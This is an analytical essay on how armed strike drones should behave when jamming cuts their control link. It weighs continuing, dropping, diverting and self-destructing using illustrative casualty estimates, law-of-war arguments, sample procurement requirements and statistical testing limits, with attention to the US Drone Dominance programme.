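Hardly anyone argues that a jammed drone should always continue its attack, but manufacturers such as TAF Drones advertise the ability to do so, and armies buy target lock largely to get it. The argument for continuing is that a person has already chosen the target and judged the attack acceptable, and little is likely to change in a few seconds. In the earlier example of a quiet village street, losing the link ten seconds before impact added less than three percentage points to the chance that somebody would arrive too late for the pilot to call off the attack. The pilot had at least looked at that street, whereas a drone that breaks off will come down somewhere he probably hasn't looked.

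Continuing is also more predictable than letting the drone fall or turn around, because the crew and any friendly troops nearby know where the warhead is going.

This argument is good when the target is a parked truck and the final approach is short, but it gets weaker with every second of flight and fails if the drone has lost its lock or the pilot marked the wrong object.

### The case for always ending the attack

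Among well-known organisations, the ICRC comes closest to this position. Its call for a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism does not cover drones that only follow a marked target, but part of its reasoning applies to them. The ICRC notes that a person's status can change "within seconds" from lawful target to protected. A driver who climbs out of a military truck with his hands up as the drone approaches may have surrendered, but once the link is lost, no operator can respond.

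Origin Robotics has already built this default into its Blaze interceptor.

In May 2026 Hanno Pevkur, then Estonia's defence minister, advised Ukraine to destroy its drones remotely if they were heading for EU territory, according to the Bulgarian outlet Actualno's *Русия нарочно отклонява украинските дронове към Прибалтика?* (2026), which cites the Estonian broadcaster ERR. His advice concerned long-range drones. A drone that has lost its link can't receive a remote command, so its self-destruct would have to trigger automatically.

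A rule with no exceptions has practical advantages. It does not depend on a tired crew's guess about who might be in the street, and an officer under pressure cannot stretch it. Investigators can also tell fairly easily whether it was followed, because any strike on a target after the link failed would break it.

Its main weakness is that "end the attack" can mean several actions. A drone ends its attack whether it self-destructs 20 metres above a street or glides into an empty field, but the results for the people below are very different. The rule also covers only the first drone, although the crew may send another an hour later.

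### Deciding by conditions set before launch

Matthew Corbett, an American lieutenant colonel writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, suggests giving drones a version of a commander's statement of intent that software can read. Commanders have long used these statements to describe the result they want and the key tasks, so that subordinates can carry on if they lose contact. In Corbett's fictional example, jamming cuts reconnaissance drones off from their operators. The drones switch to tasks that people programmed before launch and search their assigned areas. To report what they have found, they then fly back towards the place where the link failed.

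His drones never fire a weapon, and he treats lethal force without a person's explicit approval as a matter of debate. But he argues that specific tasks with a clear end help keep people involved in decisions about force. A strike drone's task could include instructions on when to stop.

Four conditions seem most relevant:

- Time remaining. Less can change in three seconds than in ninety, but a drone with three seconds left also has little room to turn.
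- Quality of the lock. A weak match is a reason to break off, but a strong one does not rule out drift.
- Type of target. Some targets justify more risk than others.
- Surroundings. These include the houses, schools and junctions within reach of the target.

The ICRC's proposed limits on targets, duration, area and the presence of civilians are also conditions of this kind. The ICRC thinks users can anticipate all foreseeable changes between activation and strike only if these limits are strict.

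This approach can fit the default to the place, but it gives people more chances to make mistakes. A crew in a hurry might launch with the settings from its last mission. The drone may also be unable to check a condition, such as whether it is inside a boundary on a map when jamming affects its satellite navigation. Somebody has to choose a default for that situation too.

### Expected casualties in two scenes

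The numbers in this comparison are invented to show how the choice works, and they don't measure how dangerous any real drone is. Expected casualties are the average number of civilians killed or injured per attack, so 0.02 means one casualty in every 50 attacks.

In both scenes, a drone loses its link while approaching a parked truck. If it continues, it may harm people at the target, or somewhere else if it has locked onto the wrong object. If it breaks off, it may harm people where it comes down, and there is a 70% chance that the crew attacks the truck again.

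On the empty track, the repeat attack is as risky as the first. In the village, the crew attacks again only if the operator can see until impact, perhaps by using a fibre-optic drone, and the repeat attack causes 0.1 casualties on average.

| Scene and default | First drone | Repeat attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty track, continue | 0.02 at the target + 0.005 from a wrong lock | None | 0.025 |
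| Empty track, drop | 0.01 | 0.7 × 0.025 = 0.0175 | 0.0275 |
| Village street, continue | 0.5 at the target + 0.1 from a wrong lock | None | 0.6 |
| Village street, drop | 0.3 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Village street, divert to empty ground | 0.02 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.09 |

On the track, continuing is better by 0.0025 casualties per attack, or one casualty in 400 attacks, which is practically a tie given such rough inputs. In the village, diverting prevents about half a casualty per attack compared with continuing.

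The table makes continuing look slightly better than it is, because it counts no second attempts for drones that continue. Some of those drones would miss, and the crew might then attack again.

### What would reverse the ranking

The repeat attack matters most on the track. There, dropping would be safer than continuing if the crew tried again less than 60% of the time. It would also be safer if a wrong lock caused more than about 0.013 casualties instead of 0.005, even though the repeat attack would carry the same extra risk.

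If a repeat attack is 70% likely and as dangerous as the first, breaking off reduces casualties in either scene only if the break-off itself harms fewer than 30% as many people as continuing would. On the track, continuing causes 0.025 expected casualties, so the limit is 0.0075. Dropping causes 0.01, so it is slightly worse than continuing.

The same rule changes the result in the village. Suppose the second operator also loses sight and his drone continues. The repeat then adds 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 casualties, so dropping leads to 0.72 in all, more than the 0.6 from continuing. Diverting is still better, at 0.44. A drop default may therefore harm more civilians than it saves if crews send another drone into the same jamming. The benefit depends on crews waiting for a better view or for the truck to leave.

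Diverting is better than dropping only if the drone reaches the empty ground often enough. If a failed diversion harms as many people as continuing, it has to succeed a little over half the time. There is no public example of a strike drone that diverts, so nobody outside the industry can judge whether that success rate is realistic.

The table omits self-destruction because its effect depends heavily on the height of the explosion. Assuming the same repeat attack in the village, self-destruction would be better than dropping if it harmed fewer than 0.3 people on average, and better than continuing if it harmed fewer than 0.53. A high explosion might meet both limits, and a low one might meet neither.

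The table also leaves out military value. When the drone breaks off, the crew doesn't try again in three cases out of ten, so the truck escapes at least that often. If the second drone also loses its link and drops, the truck survives that attack too. On the track, a crew that kept trying 70% of the time after each failure would cause 0.033 casualties on average without ever hitting the truck, and an army has good reason to prefer that the drone continue. In the village, an army would have to value the strike enough to accept about one extra civilian casualty for every two attacks.

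### What each default does to the incentive to jam

A jammer is a complete defence if jamming always ends the attack. New America's *The Future of War is Electromagnetic* (2023) describes roughly that situation in 2023, when Ukrainian operators watched their drones lose the signal and drop from the sky. An army that bought target lock to get round jammers would lose that benefit if it ended every jammed attack. Suppose jamming cuts the link in 60 of every 100 attacks, and drones that finish their attacks hit 75% of the time. The army gets 75 hits if jammed drones continue, but only 30 if it ends every jammed attack.

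An army might avoid a rule about link loss by using drones that never had a link, such as the Russian Molniyas that investigators found without an antenna. It would then be unable to call off a strike even when nobody is jamming. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover every flight that a person cannot stop.

If the drone always continues, jamming in the terminal phase no longer protects the truck. It only stops the pilot from calling off the strike, which puts anyone who walks up to the truck in more danger. These people are often the jamming side's own civilians, so its commanders would have a reason to switch the jammer off once a drone had locked on, but they would probably leave it on. They can't tell which drones have target lock, and jamming still stops drones that lack it or whose pilots have not yet marked a target.

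Defaults that depend on conditions give an enemy a different incentive, to put military targets near civilians. If it learns that jammed drones divert near houses, it can park its trucks beside houses and switch on a jammer. Additional Protocol I forbids using civilians to shield military objectives, but an army that ignored the ban would gain some protection. It would only be partial, because a fibre-optic drone could still reach the trucks and its pilot could still watch the street. Keeping the conditions secret would make them harder to exploit, but outsiders would then find it harder to check that the conditions protect anyone.

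### What the jamming side owes civilians

Under Article 58 of Additional Protocol I, the side under attack must, to the maximum extent feasible, try to move civilians away from military objectives, avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other necessary precautions for civilians under its control. *Principle of precautions*, from the NATO-linked cyber defence centre CCDCOE, calls these duties "passive precautions". *Precautions against the effects of attacks in urban areas* (2017) says they have received much less attention than the attacker's duties.

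A truck with a jammer is a military objective, so where its driver parks it matters under Article 58. A convoy may have to pass through a village, but it can usually avoid stopping at the market. A commander choosing a site for a fixed jammer can consider what lies under the drones' likely approach, since some will come down there. He can also warn residents to take shelter and stay away from fallen drones.

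"Feasible" is a broad term. When Algeria joined the Protocol, it declared that the word refers to what is feasible given the circumstances, information and means available at the time, according to the text reproduced by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. A unit that meets a drone on an open road has seconds to react and can do little beyond switching on its jammer, while an army that defends the same town for months can do much more.

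Article 58 does little for people outside the jamming side's control. Simonen notes in *Targeting a Satellite* that electronic warfare, which includes jamming, often affects civilians in third countries. The people of Rēzekne, Latvia, where a Ukrainian drone crashed in May 2026, were not under Russia's control, so other rules would have to protect them if Russian jamming sent the drone there.

An attacker keeps its legal duties even when the defender fails to meet its own. If the enemy parks its launcher beside a school, the crew still has to take precautions under Article 57 and weigh the risk to the children.

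### Who answers for a crash that jamming causes?

Lawyers disagree about whether jamming a drone is itself an attack. If it is, the jamming side has all the duties in Article 57 rather than the lighter ones that would otherwise apply.

Maxime Nijs of Ghent University thinks jamming a drone often legally counts as an attack. In *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (Articles of War, 2026), he imagines one state firing satellite-guided drones at another's headquarters. The defender jams their navigation, and one hits an apartment building. Nijs concludes that the jamming was an attack on the drones, because the defender could reasonably foresee physical harm. The deaths in the building are then incidental harm, which must not be excessive compared with the benefit of stopping the drones. In a densely populated area, the defender may have to use guns or lasers instead, if that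 is feasible and would hurt fewer people.

William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, is more doubtful in Articles of War's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026). He finds it hard to call just deflecting a weapon an attack, because the violence comes from the state that fired it. But he sees a strong case that a defender who takes complete control of the weapon and uses it to cause harm has become the attacker. Nijs agrees that deliberately steering a drone into a civilian building would be unlawful. So if Russia chose where the stray Ukrainian drones came down, as Ukraine claims, both lawyers would judge Russia more harshly than if it had only pushed the drones off course.

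Robert Lawless and Hitoshi Nasu say in *Electronic Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2024) that jamming is generally not an attack, because its effects are temporary and non-destructive. They say it is debatable whether jamming is an attack when the jammer foresees harm but does not intend it. Even when jamming is not an attack, the jammer may have to take constant care to spare civilians. Kwik, in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, also uses foreseeable harm to decide which side has the attacker's duties when one side interferes with the other's military AI.

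Nijs also argues that the attacker does not have to count harm from the defender's jamming when judging proportionality. He compares that harm to debris from a drone the defender shoots down. The attacker does have to consider that jamming makes success less likely, which reduces the civilian harm it may accept. It may also have to make its weapons robust against known interference.

His comparison with debris is weaker for a link-loss default. Debris falls where the defender's missile happens to hit the drone, but the attacker decides beforehand what a drone does when its link fails. If the crew sets it to continue and it kills a passer-by at the target, it has followed the crew's instructions, and the crew can hardly leave that death out of its estimate just because a jammer prevented a wave-off. If the crew sets the drone to drop with a live warhead, both sides have contributed, because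 the crew chose to have it fall and the jamming affected where it fell.

Each side may adopt the interpretation that suits it. The attacker could follow Nijs and leave crashes caused by jamming out of its estimate, while the defender could follow Boothby and say it attacked nobody. Neither would then count the harm to people under the drone. Both sides can foresee such crashes, so a sensible rule would require both to count the harm, even if that counts it twice.

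Politicians have assigned responsibility for stray drones before the legal questions are settled. After a NATO jet shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia on 19 May 2026, Ukraine apologised but blamed Russian electronic warfare, and Estonia and Latvia also blamed Moscow, according to Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026). In Latvia, however, the Rēzekne crash, at an empty fuel depot, had already led the defence minister, Andris Sprūds, to resign, according to Höller's *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (2026).

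### A school bus beside a rocket launcher

Suppose a crew locks a drone onto a rocket launcher on a country road. The link fails fifteen seconds before impact, and a school bus then stops beside the launcher. The crew doesn't know about the bus. If the drone continues, it may kill twenty children, and more people could die if the launcher's rockets explode.

The crew may not have broken any rule, but it could have considered school buses before launch. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one arrives in those fifteen seconds, and that a strike would then cause 20 casualties. This raises the expected casualties from continuing on the empty track by 0.02, from 0.025 to 0.045. The figure for dropping would be 0.0415, even if the repeat attack ran the same risk, so dropping becomes the better option instead of continuing. The extra risk almost disappears at night or during the school holidays,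 so a crew can choose better if it knows the local timetable.

A launcher also differs from a truck in that it may fire before a second drone arrives. Suppose its next salvo would injure or kill three civilians in a town, and it would have an 80% chance of firing if the drone broke off. Breaking off would then lead to 2.4 civilian casualties on average. That is far more than the 0.045 expected from continuing when a bus is only a remote possibility, but far less than the 20 expected when one is there. The legal test does not involve subtracting one group of civilians from another in this way, but stopping a salvo is a large military advantage.

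So the right action depends almost entirely on whether the bus is there, which only the drone can detect. Software that detects changes near the target might pick up something as large as a bus, but this would help only if the drone broke off early, because a late swerve could send it into the bus.

### A target that drives into a town

With the invented figures from the two scenes, the expected casualties from continuing rise from 0.025 to 0.6 as a moving truck passes the first houses of a village, although the drone, the target and the pilot's decision are the same.

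The drone should therefore break off early, while it is still over open ground. Dropping there has an expected loss of 0.0275, including a repeat attack on the open road. Continuing is better only if the chance that the truck reaches the village first is below about 0.4%, or one in 230. If the repeat attack runs the same risk of ending in the village, the threshold rises to about 1.4%, or one in 70, but few crews could be sure the risk is even that low when a truck is driving towards houses.

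A drone that breaks off only when it reaches the village has to come down among the people it was supposed to spare. Any boundary for breaking off has to be far enough from the houses for the drone to come down before reaching them. At 20 metres a second, a drone that needs ten seconds to turn away and come down would have to begin at least 200 metres before the first house.

If the truck is driving away from the village, the same calculation favours continuing, at least until the truck approaches the next village. A crew that can see the truck's direction when switching on the lock already has much of the information it needs.

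### Link loss long before impact

If the link fails before the pilot has marked a target, no person will have chosen anything the drone goes on to attack. The case for always ending the attack is strongest here, and even supporters of continuing have little reason to object, because their argument depends on a person having chosen the target.

Like Corbett's reconnaissance drones, a jammed strike drone could first turn back towards the place where it last had a good signal and try to regain contact, which may be better than crashing. An armed drone should not fly all the way home with a live warhead, so it would need a limit on how far it goes back and a place to divert to if the link stays down. It still has plenty of battery or fuel at that point, so it can reach more empty ground than a drone in its final dive.

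The decision is harder when the pilot has marked a target but the drone is still a minute or more away, because the pilot's last view of the street will be out of date by the time the drone arrives. This situation should become more common as lock ranges grow. A drone with a minute left has time to regain the link or divert, so a crew that wants it to continue should have a specific reason, such as a launcher that is about to fire.

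## How can the required behaviour be written down and tested?

A buyer can replace "fail safely" with requirements that a tester can mark as passed or failed, specifying, for example, how many seconds without a signal count as link loss and how long the drone may then continue. Showing that a drone breaks its rule in fewer than 1 in 100 link losses takes about 300 test flights without a failure, and the result applies only to the conditions and software tested. The main American purchasing programme for small strike drones encourages makers to let drones continue after link loss, but its published entry tests for 2026 do not include breaking off an attack.

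### Why "safe state" is too vague

The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends that an unmanned system enter a preconfigured safe state after a failure that affects safety. Under the guide, whether a state is safe depends on what the system is doing and where. Armed weapons are unsafe during transport but safe during an attack, "except to the enemy". A drone that flies on with a live warhead and one that disarms itself and drops could therefore both meet the recommendation, just as both could meet a requirement to be "fail-safe".

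The guide also recommends that operators be able to abort a mission "if appropriate and feasible", but jamming the link just before impact makes this infeasible. Its predecessor, the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007), warned that a weapon without direct human control might strike a target that was no longer hostile, a change that a person would have noticed. But that guide covered systems designed to return or be recoverable and excluded missiles, so it was not written for one-way drones.

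To decide which statements a contract needs, a buyer can use a method called STPA, which starts from the outcomes to prevent, such as a dead bystander or a live warhead in a field, and works back to the behaviour that could cause them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) explains that STPA can find dangers even when every component works as intended. For instance, tracking software that follows a marked truck into a village is working correctly, so requiring reliable tracking would not prevent the deaths that might follow.

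### What counts as link loss?

Civil aviation also has to define when a control link counts as lost. The American standards body RTCA has published guidance for civil drones whose control link is unavailable or interrupted for an unacceptably long time, according to Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS*. A contract for a strike drone has to state the longest acceptable interruption in seconds, and it can allow only a few because a diving drone approaches its target so fast.

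The contract also has to cover partial link failures. JARUS's *Guidelines on collecting and presenting system and operation information* (2021), from a group of national aviation authorities, treats a degraded link and a lost link as separate items. A buyer could count a frozen picture as link loss even if commands still get through, because the ground equipment can detect that no picture is arriving and signal the drone.

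Some links come and go, like the one in the intercepted Ukrainian video. If a drone is allowed to continue for 20 seconds after losing its link, and every brief return of the signal restarts the timer, it could continue for minutes without anyone seeing the target. The timer should restart only when the operator has a picture again and confirms the attack.

### Two sample requirements

These samples use invented numbers and assume that one second without a usable link counts as link loss.

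> **Vehicle in open country.** If no occupied building is within 500 metres of the marked vehicle, the drone may continue for up to 20 seconds after link loss while it keeps its lock. If it loses the lock or the time runs out, it must divert to a place the crew chose before launch and disarm its warhead before landing. It must not attack another target.

> **Vehicle in a built-up area.** If an occupied building is within 500 metres of the marked vehicle, the drone must divert as soon as it loses the link, and it must disarm its warhead before landing. It must not attack another target. The crew may attack again only if they expect to see the target until impact.

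Under both rules, a drone less than two seconds from impact holds its course, because it can no longer turn away. The table shows what a drone flying at 20 metres a second would do.

| What happens | Open country | Built-up area |
|---|---|---|
| The signal stops 10 seconds before impact on a parked truck | Continues and hits the truck | Breaks off 180 metres from the truck |
| The signal stops 2.5 seconds before impact on a parked truck | Continues | Continues, because it is too close when the link counts as lost |
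| The drone loses its lock five seconds after link loss | Diverts | Is already diverting |
| The link fails 450 metres behind a truck driving away at 15 metres a second | Gives up after 20 seconds, still 350 metres behind | Diverts at once |

The 500-metre distance covers the 300 metres a truck could drive towards houses within the 20-second limit, plus 200 metres for the drone to turn away and come down. With a five-second limit, 275 metres would be enough, so an army could use the open-country rule in more places. The operator selects the rule when he marks the truck and must switch to the stricter one if the truck approaches houses while the link works. After that, the drone needs only a clock to determine when to stop. A clock is easier to test than a boundary on a map and doesn't depend on satellite navigation. Diverting does depend on navigation, so a buyer would need proof that diverting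 works before adopting either rule.

The last sentence of the rule for built-up areas applies to the crew rather than the drone. It is included because breaking off may save nobody if the crew then sends a second drone into the same jamming. The time limit in the rule for open country resembles the one in the American directive on autonomous weapons. The use of different rules for different places follows from the earlier comparison of the four defaults.

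Under either rule, the operator should see which rule applies, how long the drone may continue, where it will divert and which software it carries. He should see this before launch and again when he switches on the lock. The ground equipment should record those settings along with the marked image, the time, the last report on lock quality and the moment the link failed. Neither rule yet has a permitted failure rate, so a tester cannot decide whether one live warhead among 100 diverted drones is a pass or a fail.

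### Choosing the numbers from real scenes

*Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for choosing limits like the 20 seconds. It examines the obvious fallback for a remotely driven car that loses contact with its driver, which is to brake at once until it stops. The researchers took about 186,000 starting scenes from overhead recordings of cars following one another on a straight city road. They simulated the front car braking and checked whether the car behind would hit it. They repeated this with different reaction times for the driver behind, and with the front car braking half as hard.

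| Reaction time of the driver behind | Collisions if the front car brakes firmly | Collisions if it brakes half as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 8% of scenes | 1% |
| 1.5 seconds | 27% | 6% |
| 2 seconds | 49% | 19% |
| 2.5 seconds | 65% | 37% |

These figures come from a simple model in which the driver behind brakes steadily after reacting. A second model gave rates of up to 86%. Gentler braking reduced rear-end collisions, but a car that takes longer to stop is more likely to hit something in front. The researchers also considered how serious collisions could be at speeds of up to 50 kilometres an hour, perhaps with a lorry behind. They concluded that immediate braking may be unacceptable in city traffic, even though it sounds safe. The percentages are not a forecast of crashes, because the study did not model how often links fail or how often another car follows closely.

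An army could test default behaviours using video of attacks in which the link held until impact. Analysts would assume that the link failed 5, 10, 20 or 60 seconds before impact, simulate each default behaviour, and count the people within the effect radius of where the drone would explode or land. They could then set separate time limits for villages, open roads and junctions using observed movements rather than invented arrival rates. But attacks with a working link probably happen more often where jamming is weak, and those places may differ in other ways. The attacking drone's camera also shows too little of the surroundings near the end, so analysts would need video from a second drone.

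The analogy with cars fails in two important ways. A car can stop and stay where it is, although stopping may cause a collision. The researchers also didn't need to test driving on, which they could rule out because nobody would be steering. A drone with target lock can still steer itself, so testers have to compare continuing with the other defaults.

Testers of a strike drone have to separate the harm its crew intended, such as a successful hit on the marked truck, from unintended harm. Testers of a remotely driven car can count every collision as a failure, because nobody intends the car to do harm. Drone testers also have to allow for an enemy who cuts links on purpose.

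### What the Drone Dominance programme requires

The Pentagon plans to spend $1.1 billion on small one-way attack drones in four phases through its Drone Dominance programme. S2MARTS's *Drone Dominance Program* (2026), a request to manufacturers issued in April through a military contracting scheme, sets out the second phase. The drones must cope with jamming of their control links and satellite navigation, and the test scenarios include places where communications fail completely.

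To enter the qualifying trial, a drone had to fly stably, have a wireless control link, meet rules on the origin of its parts and carry a training payload that showed whether it was safe or armed. Long-range drones then had to fly at least ten kilometres. Drones for close combat had to fly through a window and into the next room amid radio interference like that of a city. None of these pass/fail conditions required a drone to wave off, abort in any other way or follow a default behaviour when it lost its link.

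The request's list of optional features "of particular interest" includes software that lets a drone continue its mission "after the command link is severed", but not software that breaks off an attack. Judges also consider strike accuracy and feedback from military operators, so a drone that behaved badly after losing its link might lose points. But the programme keeps its scoring method private, so outsiders can't tell how much that would matter.

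The requirements for disarming are more specific. The Drone Dominance Program's payload rules, also from April 2026, require a visible indicator of whether the warhead is armed, arming by command, and "mission termination or sterilization logic". Sterilisation normally means that the warhead makes itself harmless. The rules do not specify what must trigger either action, so a payload could apparently comply even if it stayed live after the drone lost its link. The "or" also leaves open whether the warhead should explode or become harmless, which matters greatly if the drone is over a village.

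A joint military safety board reviews each drone and payload together. This makes sense because a warhead can disarm reliably only if the drone sends it the right signal at the right time. But in the second phase's final trial, a live payload did not need the board's approval if it had a waiver.

The third phase, which opened on 28 September 2026, may be stricter about software. The programme's contracting page, NSTXL's *Drone Dominance*, lists a "Weaponized UAS Software Safety Program" and a guide to the safety data that vendors must supply among the documents for that phase. These are the rules of one American programme, and British, German or Ukrainian buyers may demand something quite different.

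### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a drone breaks its link-loss rule with probability p each time it loses its link. The chance of no violations in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the chance of no violations in 300 trials is about 5%. So if testers run 300 trials without a violation, they can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit on p after n trials without a violation is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

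| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | Flights for which each company had to bring equipment to the second phase's qualifying trial |
| 32 | 9% | Average flights per company in the first phase's trial |
| 120 | 2.5% | Drones each company had to deliver before the second phase's final trial |
| 300 | 1% | A possible requirement |
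| 3,000 | 0.1% | A stricter requirement |

The average of 32 flights per company comes from Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*, which reports roughly 800 flights and 25 companies in the first trial. Those flights tested many things besides link loss, so even a perfect record would show less about link loss than the table suggests.

A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and testers would then need about 470 trials in all, with no more failures, to bring it back to 1%. Whether 1% is good enough depends on how many drones an army uses. With 5,000 link losses in three months, a rate of 1% would mean 50 drones breaking their rule, and 0.1% would mean five.

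The programme pays $4,500 for a long-range drone without its munition. At that price, destroying 300 drones would cost $1.35 million and destroying 3,000 would cost $13.5 million, or 4.5% of the $300 million minimum budget for the second phase. Trials would cost less if the drones landed intact after breaking off, but each company's design would need its own trials. Rules that depend on the situation also require more trials. Testers would need 2,400 trials to show a failure rate below 1% for each of the four events in the earlier table under both sample rules.

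### One range and one jammer

The 3/n rule assumes the trials are independent and resemble combat conditions. Trials on one range with one jammer satisfy neither condition. Suppose one in ten link losses in combat happens at dusk, and the drone always fails then. Testers who fly only at midday could record 300 successes and put the failure rate below 1%, when the true rate is at least 10%.

Nearly identical trials also provide less information than the same number of independent trials. If testers fly 30 trials a day for ten days, and each day's weather and jammer settings make all 30 succeed or all 30 fail, they have in effect run ten trials. The upper limit on the failure rate would then be 26% instead of 1%. For real trials, the limit would probably fall between these two figures.

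The remote-driving study has a similar weakness, which Brettin and colleagues acknowledge. Many of the 186,000 scenes are consecutive frames of the same two cars. When the simulated driver behind reacted instantly, collisions still occurred in 63 scenes, but all of them came from a single pair of cars.

The first Drone Dominance trial took place at one army base in Georgia in February and March 2026. According to IDGA's *Drone Dominance Program Explained*, roughly 100 military operators flew each system after two hours of training. Using that many operators helps show whether a drone works for more than a few expert pilots, but it does not test the drone in different terrain or seasons, or against enemy jammers. For the final trial of the second phase, the organisers planned not to show companies the full scenarios in advance, which makes it harder to design a drone just to pass.

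An enemy also changes its jammers in response to the drones it meets, so even a large and varied set of trials can become outdated. Testers can reduce the problem by varying the place, light, weather and type of interference. They should also report the results for each condition separately, because an average may not show that a drone works perfectly by day but never at night. Simulations can cover many more combinations, but someone has to check them against real flights, and later against recordings from combat.

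### What changes after a software update

Trials run before an update are evidence about the new version only if the update could not have affected the behaviour they tested. The Department of Defense guide applies this principle to software that learns. If such software changes how it makes decisions after validation, the validation no longer holds. The guide also recommends a safety assessment of every design change and upgrade.

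This conflicts with the programme's intended pace. S2MARTS encouraged companies to improve their drones between the qualifying trial and the final one, and planned a third-phase test site where they could adapt their systems in weeks. The joint safety review of a drone and its payload takes about 45 days. A company that released an update every month and repeated 300 trials each time would need 3,600 trials a year.

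Designers can reduce repeat testing by keeping the safety rules in a small, separate program. The guide describes a "deterministic checkpoint", where an operator or simple, predictable software reviews what more complex software plans to do and can stop it. On a strike drone, a checkpoint could enforce the 20-second limit whatever the tracking software did. Testers could then test the time limit thoroughly once and repeat only a smaller set of trials after each tracking update.

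Even with the separation, an update to the tracking software could do harm, because the checkpoint can end an attack after loss of lock only if that software reports the loss. For example, the updated software might be more likely to drift onto a hedge while reporting a good match, and the checkpoint would then let the drone continue until its time ran out. Testers would therefore need to repeat the loss-of-lock trials after any change to the tracking, even if the checkpoint had not changed.

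Ukrainian units also modify their own drones, so a crew may launch a different version from the one that passed the tests. A drone could compare its software with a list of tested versions before take-off and warn the crew if it found no match. The army would still have to decide whether the crew may launch after a warning.
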